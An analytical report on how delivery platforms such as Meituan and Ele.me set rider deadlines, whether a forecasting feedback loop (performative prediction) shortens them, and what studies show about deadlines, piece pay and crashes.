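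Across the industry, the average delivery took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. This average describes how long deliveries took, whereas Jin's numbers were upper limits for long trips. Wang Xing, Meituan's founder, said in November 2016 that its deliveries took 28 minutes on average, while Jin's limit for 3 kilometres that year was an hour. So a typical rider did not lose 22 minutes, and the riders with the longest trips may have lost the most spare time.

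Some deadlines were too short because the software planned routes that nobody could legally ride. Xiao Dao, a Meituan rider in Guizhou, had a screenshot of the app directing him to ride almost 2 kilometres against the traffic to reach a hospital. He said it had also directed him over footbridges closed to e-bikes and through walls. A video blogger known as Caodao, who worked for Meituan for less than a week, found that the app was giving her walking directions, for which the direction of traffic doesn't matter, and calculating the delivery time from that route.

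Another rider told Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, about an order that the system listed as 5 kilometres but that required a 7-kilometre ride. At 25 km/h, the legal maximum for an e-bike, 5 kilometres takes 12 minutes and 7 takes almost 17. A rider who obeys the speed limit is therefore about five minutes behind, even without delays from red lights or slow lifts.

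Lifts could be very slow. A rider called A Fei described a 74-storey tower in Chongqing with one goods lift for all the delivery riders, where he waited more than ten minutes to go up and about as long to come down. At a Beijing hospital, he once spent so long getting one lunch to the surgery building that his next six orders were late.

Bad weather made the problem worse, and managers intervened most directly then. Normally the software at Jin's station stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12. During storms and holidays, orders surged, some riders got far too many and others almost none, and Jin moved orders between riders by hand. The limit of 12 did not apply to orders he moved, and one rider ended up with 26 at once. On another occasion, a station of just over 30 riders delivered 1,000 orders in three hours, or about one order per rider every five and a half minutes.

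An Ele.me station manager told *Renwu* that orders were moved by hand to get the most speed out of every rider, not to help them. Jin fined riders who took time off in bad weather for anything less than a serious family or health reason. After a typhoon hit Shanghai in August 2019, a screenshot circulated of a manager forbidding leave for three days and threatening double penalties for absence. Jin could once ask Meituan to shrink the delivery area when his station could not cope, but he said the company stopped allowing this after 2018.

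Geng Zi, a Meituan rider in Hunan, worked through one such storm until after two in the morning and fell off his scooter several times. His pay that month was lower than usual because so many of the orders had been late.

### Penalties, levels and workarounds

In 2020, the penalty for late delivery depended on the kind of rider. Crowdsourced riders lost half the fee for a late order, even if it was only one second late, according to the Chinese text of the investigation (the English translation has "a minute"). Bad reviews did not affect them. For station riders, both reviews and the share of orders delivered on time mattered. A Meituan station rider in Hunan lost 0.1 yuan per order if his on-time rate fell below 98%, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97%.

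The deduction of ten or twenty cents applied to every order. Suppose a rider delivers 800 orders in a month. With 16 late ones, the on-time rate is 98% and there is no deduction. The seventeenth late order costs the rider ten cents on all 800, or 80 yuan, which is about what the rider earns from 12 deliveries at the 6.5 yuan that Zhu remembered getting for one. A rider close to the threshold therefore has a much stronger reason to run a red light than the fee for that order alone would give.

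The managers had similar incentives. A station usually had to keep late orders below 3%, or its rating would fall and the platform would pay it less per delivery. Stations in the bottom 10% of their region at the end of the year risked closure. A rider who was often late could expect a talk from the station manager, then from increasingly senior managers. Sun said that eventually nobody on the team would like that rider any more.

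Both platforms also used a game-like system in which riders earned points for delivering more orders, being punctual and getting good reviews. Meituan's levels went from Normal through Bronze, Silver, Gold and Diamond to King. A crowdsourced rider in one south-eastern city needed 140 orders in a week, with 97% on time, to reach Silver and get a bonus of 140 yuan. With 200 orders, the rider reached Gold and got 220 yuan. A rider with 140 orders lost the whole bonus on the fifth late delivery. Ele.me paid station riders more per order as their monthly total rose, from 5 yuan below 500 orders to 6 yuan between 800 and 1,000. Points went back to zero every week or month, so riders had to earn their level again each time.

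Safety checks also took up riders' time. In Meituan's "Smiling Action", which began around June 2017, the app picked riders at random and gave them five minutes to stop and send a photograph showing their face, helmet, uniform and badge. Riders who missed the check could lose 300 to 1,000 yuan or be suspended. Riders told *Renwu* that the check had come up while they were climbing stairs, waiting for lifts or carrying too many orders in heavy rain.

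Riders found ways to cope. They joked and shared cigarettes with restaurant owners to get their orders cooked sooner. One carried a spare bottle of cola to refill cups that spilled when he crashed. A Fei persuaded a customer on the 14th floor to come down seven floors while he climbed the other seven. After Zhu fell and spilled an expensive meal, he asked the customer to cancel the order and paid for the meal himself.

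The most effective workarounds were illegal. A rider in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order, which he thought saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying all the traffic rules would halve the orders he could deliver in a day. None of the riders *Renwu* interviewed had an e-bike that met the national standard, and their bikes typically reached 40 km/h.

Sun calls this kind of rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm". The software calculates the deadline for a trip that is faster than a lawful one. Riders cannot change the deadline, so they meet it by speeding or taking forbidden shortcuts, and the platform records the order as delivered on time.

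### The alleged loop

Sun worried that this record leads to shorter deadlines, and she explained why in a passage of the Chinese text that is missing from Chuang's translation. Every delivery adds data to the platform's systems, and because riders hurry to avoid late penalties, the data fill up with fast deliveries. The platform trains its forecasting model on these data, so the model predicts shorter delivery times and the next deadlines are shorter. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) described the same process as a vicious cycle, in which riders race to meet a target and then find it lower the next time.

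An invented model makes the claim precise. Suppose that riders aim to finish a little early and always take 95% of the time they have. The platform then uses the time they took as the next deadline. If d(n) is the deadline after n rounds of retraining, then

d(n+1) = 0.95 × d(n)

Suppose a delivery deadline starts at 40 minutes and falls to 38, then 36.1, then 34.3, and that nobody can make the delivery safely and lawfully in less than 36 minutes. The third reduction puts the deadline below that minimum, even though no engineer chose this and each forecast matched the latest data.

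Changing the data before training prevents this. If a trip took less than its lawful minimum, the platform can record it as having taken the minimum. A 34-minute delivery of this order would go into the training data as 36 minutes.

| Round of retraining | Deadline from raw data | Deadline from floored data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 min | 40 min |
| 1 | 38 min | 38 min |
| 2 | 36.1 min | 36.1 min |
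| 3 | 34.3 min | 36 min |
| 4 | 32.6 min | 36 min |

Riders who still finish in 95% of the time now arrive after 34.2 minutes, but this no longer shortens anyone's deadline. They may keep speeding for other reasons, such as fitting in more orders. The platform would have to calculate the lawful minimum from legal routes and speeds, and include time for traffic lights and lifts. If it used the walking directions that Caodao got, this minimum would be too low to help.

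The raw version of this model is too simple because its deadline keeps shrinking towards zero, while real deliveries include delays that a shorter deadline can't remove. One rider told *Renwu* that a restaurant put his soup on the stove only after he arrived, and he waited 40 minutes for it to cook. In a more realistic loop, the deadline would stop shrinking at some point, and what matters for riders is whether that point is above or below the safe minimum.

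### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that change what they predict, which it calls performative. One example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. An estimate of when dinner will arrive need not be performative, but it becomes so once the platform fines riders for missing it.

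In ordinary machine learning, engineers look for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data, but here the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the pattern of data that appears when a model with settings θ is in use. Retraining means collecting data from D(θ), finding the settings that fit those data best, putting them into use and repeating the process.

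"Performative Prediction" defines two possible goals for this process. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest expected loss after accounting for its effect on people. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining approaches a stable model. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and a small change in the model must not change the data too much. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

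The 95% loop meets the conditions if the loss is the squared error. Cutting the deadline by one minute shortens trips by 0.95 minutes. Because this is less than a full minute, the deadlines converge, meaning they eventually stop changing. But they converge to zero, so convergence doesn't guarantee that anyone can meet them safely.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. In a delivery, this might be the cooking time. Hardt, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, assumes that the average outcome is a sum of this stable part and a part proportional to the model's last prediction. For the deadline, this gives

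d(n+1) = a + b × d(n)

where a is the stable part in minutes and b is how strongly trip times respond to the deadline. As long as b is between 0 and 1, the deadline settles at a / (1 − b). The 95% loop has a = 0 and b = 0.95. Now take a = 14 and b = 0.6. The deadline starts at 40 minutes and goes to 38 as before, but then to 36.8, 36.1 and 35.6, and it settles at 35. That is still a minute below the safe minimum of 36.

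The 35-minute forecast is exactly right because riders given 35 minutes take 35 minutes. The model has become accurate partly because riders work to the deadlines based on its forecasts, so an engineer who checks only the forecast error will find nothing wrong.

Hardt also shows that adding a penalty on large predictions can stabilize loops in which the model's influence is much stronger. This is useful in other applications, but here it would backfire by shortening deadlines, since a large prediction is a generous deadline. In this example, a penalty of strength 0.1 in Hardt's formula would lower the settling point to 14 / (1.1 − 0.6), or 28 minutes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general way to reach stability, without assumptions about how people respond to predictions. It uses algorithms with low regret, meaning that their predictions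 do almost as well as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. This method also guards against a runaway loop, but it would not make a deadline safe unless the loss included safety.

### Did the loop shorten deadlines in practice?

The mathematics shows only that such a loop could happen. Sun had been in contact with almost a hundred riders over four years and had talked to some of the programmers, but she inferred how the companies trained their models.

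If nothing else changes, three consecutive deadlines are enough to calculate both a and b in Hardt's formula. In the example that settles at 35 minutes, the first two cuts are 2 minutes and 1.2 minutes, so b is 1.2 divided by 2, or 0.6. The limits that Jin remembered were 60, 45 and 38 minutes. The cuts of 15 and 7 minutes make b about 0.47 and a 17, so the limit would settle at about 32 minutes. This doesn't show that the formula explains the cuts, because any three limits in which the second cut is smaller than the first will fit it equally well, whatever caused the cuts. Hardt also notes that the method fails when the environment changes between rounds, and Chinese food delivery changed enormously between 2016 and 2018.

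The cuts Jin saw look more like managers' decisions. He got notices to speed up, and the limits fell in large steps, the first from one round number to another. A model that gradually learned from faster trips would be more likely to take off a minute here and there without an announcement, which is closer to what happened to Zhu. The two explanations can also work together. If managers see that nearly everyone meets a 45-minute limit and therefore cut it to 38, faster deliveries still lead to shorter limits, as in Sun's loop, but through a manager's decision. Sun told *Renwu* that the platforms made the rules and the programmers carried them out.

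Competition gave managers a reason to shorten deadlines. Xiong Chongjun, a traffic officer in Shenzhen, blamed it for the change, and so did Sina Online's opinion piece *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), which argued that platforms kept cutting delivery times to become more efficient and reduce costs. Restaurants also pressed for speed. Li Lei, who recruited restaurants for a Meituan station in Zhengzhou, said that their main concern was how fast riders arrived, and that those in busy districts could switch to another station if theirs was too slow.

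Customers also got used to the speed. Jing Jing, in Shanghai, used to watch a 45-minute television episode while waiting for a salad. After the usual wait dropped to 26 minutes, Jing Jing called the rider five times when a delivery took more than 30. Customers' expectations therefore also create a feedback loop, which correcting the training data would not stop.

Deliveries can also become quicker without anyone riding faster, for example because trips get shorter. Meituan's riders travelled about a quarter less per order in 2022 than in 2019, while delivery times fell by about a fifth, so this later improvement does not require higher speeds. But shorter average trips cannot explain what Jin and Zhu described, because they compared deadlines for the same distance.

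Denser orders might partly explain the shorter deadlines, since a rider who starts closer to the restaurant finishes a 3-kilometre delivery sooner at the same speed. In his 2020 newspaper column *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, Huang Hao, an accounting professor in Hong Kong, named the growing number of riders as one cause but gave more weight to machine learning. *Advances in Machine Learning for Real-Time Delivery*, by Meituan's engineers, credits the company's AI systems with cutting delivery times from about an hour to about 30 minutes. Those systems include dispatch and pricing as well as forecasting. Neither source separates the effect of better dispatch from that of riders hurrying to meet tighter deadlines.

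Some evidence also suggests that the squeeze did not affect every order. Riders told Chen and colleagues in the summer of 2021 that the software gave them more time when it rained, about half an hour more according to one, and up to an hour in total when they were carrying seven or eight orders. They considered these adjustments reasonable and even humane. But the interviews were few, and they took place after the platforms had responded to *Renwu*, with Meituan promising riders eight extra minutes. They are therefore better evidence about 2021 than about the years when the limits were falling.

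On-time rates from the same study are mixed evidence for the loop. The typical crowdsourced rider was late with nearly half of their orders, and late trips would tend to lengthen the next forecast. But station riders, who delivered most of the meals, were usually on time, as the loop would require. Neither figure shows how early or late the orders were, and arriving eight minutes early affects the next forecast very differently from arriving one second early.

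Managers' decisions are the best-documented cause of the cuts between 2016 and 2018, and competition was a likely motive. The unlawful routes show that some deadlines were too short from the start. The loop may well have made things worse, but nobody outside the companies has shown how much it contributed.

The data that would show why deadlines became shorter probably exist. A researcher would need the deadlines for trips of the same length over several years, the dates when the company retrained the model or changed a rule by hand, and an account of which trips went into the training data. Meituan's public sample covers only eight days, which is far too short.

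A still better test would be an experiment in which a platform stopped retraining the deadline model in some randomly chosen cities for six months and continued as usual in others. If the loop is real, deadlines for the same distance should fall in the cities where retraining continued, compared with those where it stopped. Switching methods every two hours, as DoorDash did in its dispatch experiment, would not work, because riders' habits and the training data need time to affect each other. The platform could also use riders' GPS traces to check how much of any time saved came from shorter waits at restaurants, which are harmless to riders, and how much came from less time on the road, which may mean that riders went faster or ran red lights.

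## Do deadlines and piece pay cause crashes?

A tight deadline can lead to a crash if it makes a rider hurry and take risks. Piece pay can do the same without a deadline, since a rider who finishes sooner can fit in another delivery. Riders in many countries say that all of this happens. Measuring it is harder, and the most careful measurements so far concern bonuses and riding speed rather than deadlines and injuries.

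### What accident counts can show

In the first half of 2019, Shanghai had 325 traffic accidents involving delivery workers, which killed five people and injured 324. The total covers parcel couriers as well as food riders (Lee, 2019, *上半年上海快递、外卖行业交通事故325起 饿了么占34.2%*). Ele.me had 111 of the accidents and Meituan 109 (Yao, *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*), so about a third involved other companies.

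Shanghai police said that accidents involving delivery workers caused one death *or injury* every 2.5 days in early 2017. This is often misquoted as one delivery worker's death every 2.5 days, which would mean 146 deaths a year. Sina Online reports 117 accidents, 9 deaths and 134 injuries for the whole of 2017, or about one death every 41 days.

At the pace of early 2019, the year would have ended with 650 accidents, more than five times as many as in 2017. But there would have been only 10 deaths, compared with 9 two years earlier. If riding had become five times as dangerous, deaths should have risen more, although numbers this small vary a lot by chance. The police may instead have recorded more minor accidents once delivery workers had become a public concern. Orders were also growing quickly, so deaths per order may have fallen.

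A count of accidents doesn't show how dangerous the work is unless it is divided by orders, hours or kilometres. If accidents in a city double while orders triple, accidents per order fall by a third. Measuring the effect of deadlines also requires comparing riders' accident rate with that of people who ride similar e-bikes on the same streets at the same hours but have no deadlines.

Australian figures differ between sources and are hard to interpret without knowing how much riding is done for work. Centre for WHS's *Road safety messaging trial with food delivery workers in the gig economy* (2021), from a government research centre in New South Wales, says that the state's safety regulator received one report of an incident involving a food rider in 2017 and 19 in the first half of 2020. The Week's *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger* (2026) puts serious injuries in the same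 state at 2 in 2017 and 75 in 2020. Both series rise steeply, but the gap between them suggests that the figures depend heavily on who is counting. Across Australia, five riders died between September and November 2020, and a transport union had counted at least 18 deaths by 2024. In Victoria, one in 20 people who went to hospital with e-bike injuries over five years said they had been working. That share would suggest that working riders face a higher risk than other riders if work made up 1% of e-bike riding, but a lower risk if it made up 20%.

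The South Korean figures show trends, not crash rates. Rider deaths rose 2.6 times in five years, according to Moon's *'Rider' Deaths Increase 2.6 Times in 5 Years*. Claims on riders' accident insurance tripled in three years, according to Asia Economy's *'Delivery Workers' Safety Blind Spot'*, but claims also rise when more riders have insurance. Some riders' crashes are also missing from the claims data, because some local branch managers asked riders to opt out of the insurance. Turkey has no official count of courier deaths. A couriers' association there counted at least 44 in 2025, Bianet reported, and thought the true number might be higher.

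In the United States, the systems that track work injuries don't reliably cover the self-employed, so researchers have used surveys. *Do you speed when you dash?*, by Hagan-Haynes, Brooks-Russell and colleagues, describes a survey of 500 couriers in New York City, most of them on bikes. Nearly half had been in a collision, and three quarters had paid for medical treatment themselves. *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*, by Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues (2025), reports a survey in Milan in which 39% of riders had had at least one road accident in the past year. These numbers are high, but they have no comparison group, and someone who cycles eight hours a day for any reason will have more accidents than someone who cycles to the office.

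The nearest thing to an official rate comes from Taiwan. Hsieh, in *Ticket uptick for food delivers*, describes a report by the National Audit Office on 101,992 people registered to deliver for Uber Eats and Foodpanda. In one year, food riders ran red lights in 19,868 recorded cases and exceeded the speed limit by 20 to 40 km/h in 9,054. That is about 19 red-light cases and 9 speeding cases per 100 registered riders. (One rider may account for several, and some registered riders probably hardly work.)

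The audit also found that accidents in which the food rider was at fault rose from 888 to 4,019 in four years, and from 31% to 61% of all cases. If there were just more riders, riding as before, the number of accidents would rise but the riders' share of the blame should stay about the same. Something seems to have changed in how they rode, who became a rider, or how the police assigned blame.

### What riders say makes them take risks

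Song and Fielbaum (2026) interviewed ten Uber Eats riders in Sydney and traced three dangerous habits (running red lights, using a phone while riding and riding on footpaths) to six features of the platform. Riders receive several orders at once, wait while restaurants cook, compete for the best orders, chase bonuses, depend on customers' reviews and carry pre-orders, which customers expect at a set time. These features leave riders less time before the estimated arrival, make them feel they must answer the phone at once, and lead customers to message them during the ride.

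One rider said that when they had two orders, the app often directed them to deliver the second one first. The first customer waited a long time and sent messages, so the rider took risks to catch up. In this case the time pressure came from the sequence of stops, not from a shortened deadline.

Riders check their phones whether or not they are late, because the app sends new offers while they are moving and a rider who doesn't look loses the order to someone else. Adding ten minutes to every deadline would not reduce this danger. Interviews like these are useful for finding such mechanisms, but a sample of ten people working for one company in one city can't show how common each one is.

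Hagan-Haynes and colleagues, some of whom work at the US government's institute for occupational safety, searched a much larger and messier source, a year of posts on three Reddit forums for DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats couriers, most of whom drive cars. They found 87 posts, with 1,970 comments, in which couriers used the word "speed" about their own driving. They then sorted the 453 passages that gave a reason for speeding or not speeding.

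| Reason | Passages | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of driving records | 145 | Slower |
| The company monitors speed | 98 | Slower |
| Speeding isn't worth the consequences | 89 | Slower |
| On-time ratings | 51 | Faster |
| Speeding is acceptable | 42 | Faster |
| Pay by time | 17 | Slower |
| Large tips shown in advance | 11 | Faster |

Wilkins, in *A New Study Found Something Disturbing About the Way Delivery Workers Drive*, concluded from this that the job mattered much more than riders' own attitudes. Of the 453 passages, 322 concern the job, but about four fifths of those are about reasons to slow down, chiefly the fear of losing an account over a speeding ticket. Among the passages about reasons to speed, 62 concern the job and 42 concern personal attitudes, a much narrower gap. Forum posts are also a poor guide to how common a motive is, since people post about whatever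 has just annoyed or frightened them.

In the posts, one rider calculated that being on time for about three quarters of trips would require driving well above the speed limit. Another raced to deliver an order because the customer had tipped $30 for a 1.6-mile trip. A third slowed down whenever the app showed the car's speed in red, and wondered whether the company wanted drivers to be on time or to obey the law. New riders seemed to feel more pressure than experienced ones, who had learned to report slow kitchens in the app and refuse orders from restaurants that kept them waiting.

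The 17 passages about pay by time came from only 15 people, but they bear directly on piece pay. Some riders in places such as California and New York City could choose to earn by time instead of by delivery. Several who did so said they had stopped rushing, and one had begun to "enjoy red lights". These accounts are more useful than a comparison of two different groups of riders because they describe how the same people's driving changed after their pay changed. But riders who were already tired of rushing may have been more likely to choose pay by time.

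In *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues are confident that penalties and delivery targets do more than the wish to earn to push riders above a safe speed. Their evidence is testimony from New York, India, Thailand, South Korea and China, which they call anecdotal, and private conversations. A Zomato rider in India described constant calls warning of a penalty while the phone buzzed on the road. In China, a rider called Wei Lai told *Renwu* that he saw a speeding car kill a colleague who had run a red light. Wei Lai did not stop, because his own order was nearly late, and his phone then buzzed with another order.

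The testimony is strong evidence that penalties matter, but it can't show whether they matter more than pay, because for many riders a late penalty is a loss of pay. A Thai rider whom Zhang and colleagues quote blamed both, saying that the company sets targets because it wants money and riders try to hit them for the same reason. If penalties are the main cause, a platform could make riding safer by abolishing them, but if riders hurry mostly to fit in another order, they would go on hurrying.

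### Fatigue

Exhaustion can also cause riders to crash, with or without a deadline. *Study on Instant Delivery Service Riders' Safety and Health* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,742 delivery workers in Beijing and Wuhan between June 2020 and June 2021. More than a quarter often had physical problems such as headaches, dizziness or heart discomfort. About half sometimes felt so irritable that they wanted to drop the goods on the ground, and another fifth often felt this way. On an index of work burden that combined scores for symptoms and working conditions, 58% of the sample were in a "danger zone" and another 6% were at high risk.

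The sample is large but not random. The researchers reached workers through their companies' managers, with help from government, and chose 12 large firms that they thought followed labour law best. Workers who fill in a form about exhaustion at a depot may well play it down, so the true figures could be worse. Many of the firms deliver parcels, and parcel couriers may have different problems from meal couriers.

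The survey also reports a strong effect of labour intensity on safety and health. Part of this link comes from the safety and health index itself, which includes questions about overtime, sudden increases in workload and mental pressure from work. The results support the claim that many delivery workers were overworked, but the index doesn't count crashes, so it can't be used to estimate how many workers crashed as a result.

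Another survey, *Delivery riders' safety and delivery efficiency in on-demand food delivery industry*, finds that riders under stress drive more riskily, and that one form of algorithmic monitoring strengthens this link.

### Measuring how riders ride

In Taiwan, Hsu, Lee and Io Wong (2024) filmed riders for *Time is money* rather than relying on riders' accounts of their own driving. They flew drones over junctions with traffic lights and used video-recognition software to plot each motorcycle's position ten times a second. They then compared how hard Uber Eats riders, Foodpanda riders and ordinary motorcyclists accelerated as they left the lights, and how often each group wove from side to side.

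Uber Eats paid riders bonuses for completing a certain number of orders within a strict period, and its riders consistently accelerated harder and wove to the left more often than ordinary motorcyclists. Foodpanda raised its rates during busy bonus hours, and its riders wove to the right more often, particularly in those hours. The risky riding therefore roughly followed the times when bonuses were available. That would fit with bonuses causing it, but the two companies may attract different people, and the streets are also full during bonus hours.

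A further study by Hsu dealt with the first of these problems by using a case-crossover design, which compares the same person's riding at different moments. Forty motorcycle riders in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, wore sensors that recorded their speed, acceleration and exposure to heat while they worked, along with the bonus offers they received. A reckless temperament or an old motorcycle can't explain the result, because neither changes during the day.

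After bonus offers, riders went faster, were more likely to speed, and accelerated and braked more harshly. Hot, humid weather made the speeding worse. This is the best evidence that pay incentives change how riders ride. The study wasn't quite an experiment, because platforms tend to offer bonuses when demand is high, and crowded streets alone could cause harsh braking. But crowding is unlikely to explain the higher speeds, since it usually slows people down. The study measured risky riding but not injuries, which would be hard to study with 40 people.

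The largest experiment on deadlines is an Australian trial that the Centre for WHS published in 2021. Platforms told the researchers they intended delivery times as estimates, while riders took them as requirements. An earlier survey found that only 5% of riders "never" rushed. So the researchers tested whether riders would slow down if the company explained what the times meant.

One platform randomly split 14,281 riders in Sydney and Melbourne into two groups. It sent one group a weekly message for four weeks in April and May 2021, and sent the other none. In the messages, the platform said it would tell customers about delays, suggested allowing "safety time", said most riders put safety before speed, and encouraged riders to plan for holdups. The trial covered more than 1.6 million deliveries, most of them by car.

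The messages made no detectable difference to average speed, which was about 14 km/h. Adjusted for vehicle type and experience, the message group's average speed was 0.04 km/h higher, with a margin of error of about ±0.11 km/h. The trial was large enough for this result to make even a 1% slowdown across the fleet unlikely.

Two thirds of the group never opened a message. Those who did were 0.41 km/h slower than the riders who got none, but the more likely explanation is that careful riders are the ones who open safety messages, a possibility the researchers also raise. If reading a message slowed a third of the group by 0.41 km/h, the whole group's average speed should have fallen by about 0.13 km/h, which would probably have been detectable in the trial. The Centre for WHS therefore seems too generous in calling the messages "modestly effective" on the basis of the 0.41 km/h difference.

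The trial tried to change what riders believed about deadlines, not the deadlines themselves, so it doesn't show that deadlines don't matter. It apparently didn't change those beliefs either. Riders in both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the platform would penalize them for being a few minutes late, with 28% saying it would and 58% saying it wouldn't, though only 4% of riders answered. Whatever the message said, riders in both groups could still earn more by finishing sooner.

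Kavta and colleagues surveyed 202 riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen who were under less of this pressure, since they earned by the hour and the company only warned those who were often late. The riders chose between a known route of 8 to 15 minutes and a safer one of 18 to 25 minutes. The safer route carried a 20% to 80% lower chance of an accident or a close call, and in some questions it came with an extra payment of €0.50 to €1.50. Both the safety information and the money made riders more willing to take the longer route.

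The routes were hypothetical, so riders gave up nothing by choosing the safe one on a form. One of the researchers also worked for Just Eat Takeaway.com, a delivery company. Still, the result suggests that indifference to danger isn't the only reason riders speed. Someone paid by the hour loses no wages by taking ten minutes longer. Asking riders on piece pay the same questions would show how much of the difference comes from pay.

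### Crashes before and after a platform arrives

Some researchers study crashes across whole cities instead of riders' behaviour. They usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crashes in cities where a platform arrived with the change in cities where it did not. Suppose crashes rise from 100 to 130 in a city that gets the platform and from 100 to 110 in a similar city that doesn't. The smaller rise suggests that 10 of the first city's 30 extra crashes would have happened anyway, so researchers attribute the other 20 to the platform.

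*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) applies this to China's dominant delivery platform, which entered different cities at different times. It also matches similar cities and uses instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of the platform's arrival from the reasons it chose a city. Accidents showed a statistically significant rise after the platform arrived. The abstract gives no effect size, and "significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the term could describe a rise of 1% or 30%.

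The study attributes crashes to rigid delivery times. It draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A rider who is about to be late may therefore run a red light to avoid losing money. This is plausible, but the arrival of a platform also puts a large number of e-bikes on the road, which could itself lead to more crashes.

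A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. The number of delivery crashes is

crashes = orders × kilometres per order × crashes per kilometre

If riders deliver 10 million orders in the platform's first year, travelling 3 kilometres for each, and ordinary e-bike riders have two crashes per million kilometres, the riders would add 60 crashes even if they never hurried. If a difference-in-differences study found 80 extra crashes, deadlines, piece pay, fatigue, phones and inexperience could together account for only the remaining 20. The calculation would change if some customers would otherwise have driven to the restaurant.

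The Chinese study also finds a larger effect where the platform had more "algorithmic friction", where customers were more impatient and where riders were more vulnerable. If friction is a good measure of tight deadlines, this pattern is consistent with deadlines causing crashes. But cities with impatient customers may also have more orders, so the pattern doesn't fully separate the effect of the software from that of traffic.

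Ride-hailing may increase fatal crashes by adding traffic, even if drivers don't hurry. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2018) used the dates when Uber and Lyft arrived in large American cities and found about 3% more traffic deaths and fatal accidents afterwards, including additional pedestrian deaths. They favoured more driving as the explanation. Barrios and colleagues (2023) also found more hours of traffic delay and more new car registrations after ride-hailing arrived, especially in cities where people had relied on public transport and carpools. They put the annual cost in lives at $5.33 billion to $13.24 billion.

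Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used Uber's records of the number and location of rides to estimate that ride-hailing had cut US traffic deaths by 4.0% and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. The effect was concentrated at night and at weekends, when ride-hailing is most likely to replace drunk driving. A revised version put the reduction at 5.4% in areas where ride-hailing operates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023).

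Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Studies based on Uber's arrival date treat a city with a handful of its cars the same as one with thousands, whereas ride records show where people used the service. A Cato Institute research brief called the findings from arrival dates inconsistent and often contradictory. City Observatory's *Unsafe Uber?* remained sceptical of the 3% estimate even after the paper reporting it was revised. Anderson and Davis have the better measure of activity, but they depended on Uber for it.

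Their result doesn't suggest that delivery platforms save lives, because food delivery has no obvious equivalent of the drunk driver who leaves the car at home. But the Chinese study also relies on arrival dates, so their result is a reason to be careful with it.

To isolate the effect of deadlines, a platform would have to vary them while keeping the number of trips the same. The trial would have to be large because injuries are rare. If one order in 100,000 leads to an injury, a platform would need about 150 million orders under each of two deadlines to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in injuries. Meituan handles around 90 million orders a day, so it would have enough in less than four days. Assigning deadlines by district instead of by order would require more orders, perhaps ten times as many, and the trial would then take about a month. The injury insurance that now covers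 every Meituan order could supply the claims data.

### The platforms' reply

Grubhub told Wilkins that it had zero tolerance for unsafe driving. It also said that its arrival estimates account for route, distance and traffic and "assume adherence to the rules of the road". If so, a rider who drives lawfully should normally be able to arrive on time.

A time estimate can allow for a lawful drive and still fail to protect the rider if it leaves out other parts of the delivery. The Australian researchers found that delivery times did not always allow for finding a parking space or locking up a bike. Several people on Reddit complained that the app kept the original time for one order while they waited at a restaurant for another, so they started the drive late. Grubhub could settle much of the argument by publishing how often riders who stay within the speed limit arrive on time.

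South Korean officials have twice examined whether delivery platforms contribute to accidents, with different results. In December 2021, after 16 platform workers had died that year, the labour ministry fined 12 companies. Its inspectors found missing helmet checks and other lapses, but no platform that restricted delivery times enough to cause accidents, according to Asia Economy's *16 Deaths Among Platform Workers This Year*. *Labour ministry study links delivery app algorithms to increased accident risks* (Hwang, 2026) reports that a 2026 study for the same ministry found that delivery algorithms may put pressure on riders and contribute to accidents. The study's main example was the "time-limited mission", a bonus for completing a quota of orders within a fixed period. The two findings are compatible, since a company can set a generous deadline for each order and still offer a bonus that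 encourages riders to rush.

In China, Meituan, JD.com and Taobao's delivery service announced in August 2026 that they would stop counting time spent at red lights toward delivery deadlines, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). Until then, stopping at a red light used up some of the time a rider had left to deliver the order.

### How strong each link is

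Deadlines very likely make riders hurry. Riders in several countries have said so in interviews, surveys and forum posts, and it is unlikely that they all misunderstood their own motives. The size of the effect is unknown because none of these studies lengthened a deadline and measured whether riders slowed down. The evidence that pay makes riders hurry is stronger because a study in Kaohsiung used sensors, but it tested a bonus on top of piece pay. For ordinary piece pay, the main evidence is what people say about switching to pay by time.

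Good evidence also links hurry to rule-breaking. Hagan-Haynes and colleagues cite a British comparison of motorcycle riders who delivered hot food, some for apps and some as restaurant employees. The app riders were more likely to break speed limits, to say that time pressure made them speed, and to run red lights. They also had more penalty points on their licences and were more likely to have had a crash that caused damage or injury. Both groups carried hot food by motorcycle, so the type of work can't explain the whole difference. However, apps may attract people who like to ride fast, or give riders more trips a day.

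Breaking traffic rules makes injury more likely. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an e-bike at 40 km/h, which many of *Renwu*'s riders could reach, needs about two and a half times the distance it needs at the legal limit of 25 km/h. Speed was a factor in about a third of fatal crashes in the United States in 2021. A 25-year-old rider who delivered about 1,000 orders a month told Yao that his accidents, all minor, had come from crossing on red, riding the wrong way or using prohibited roads.

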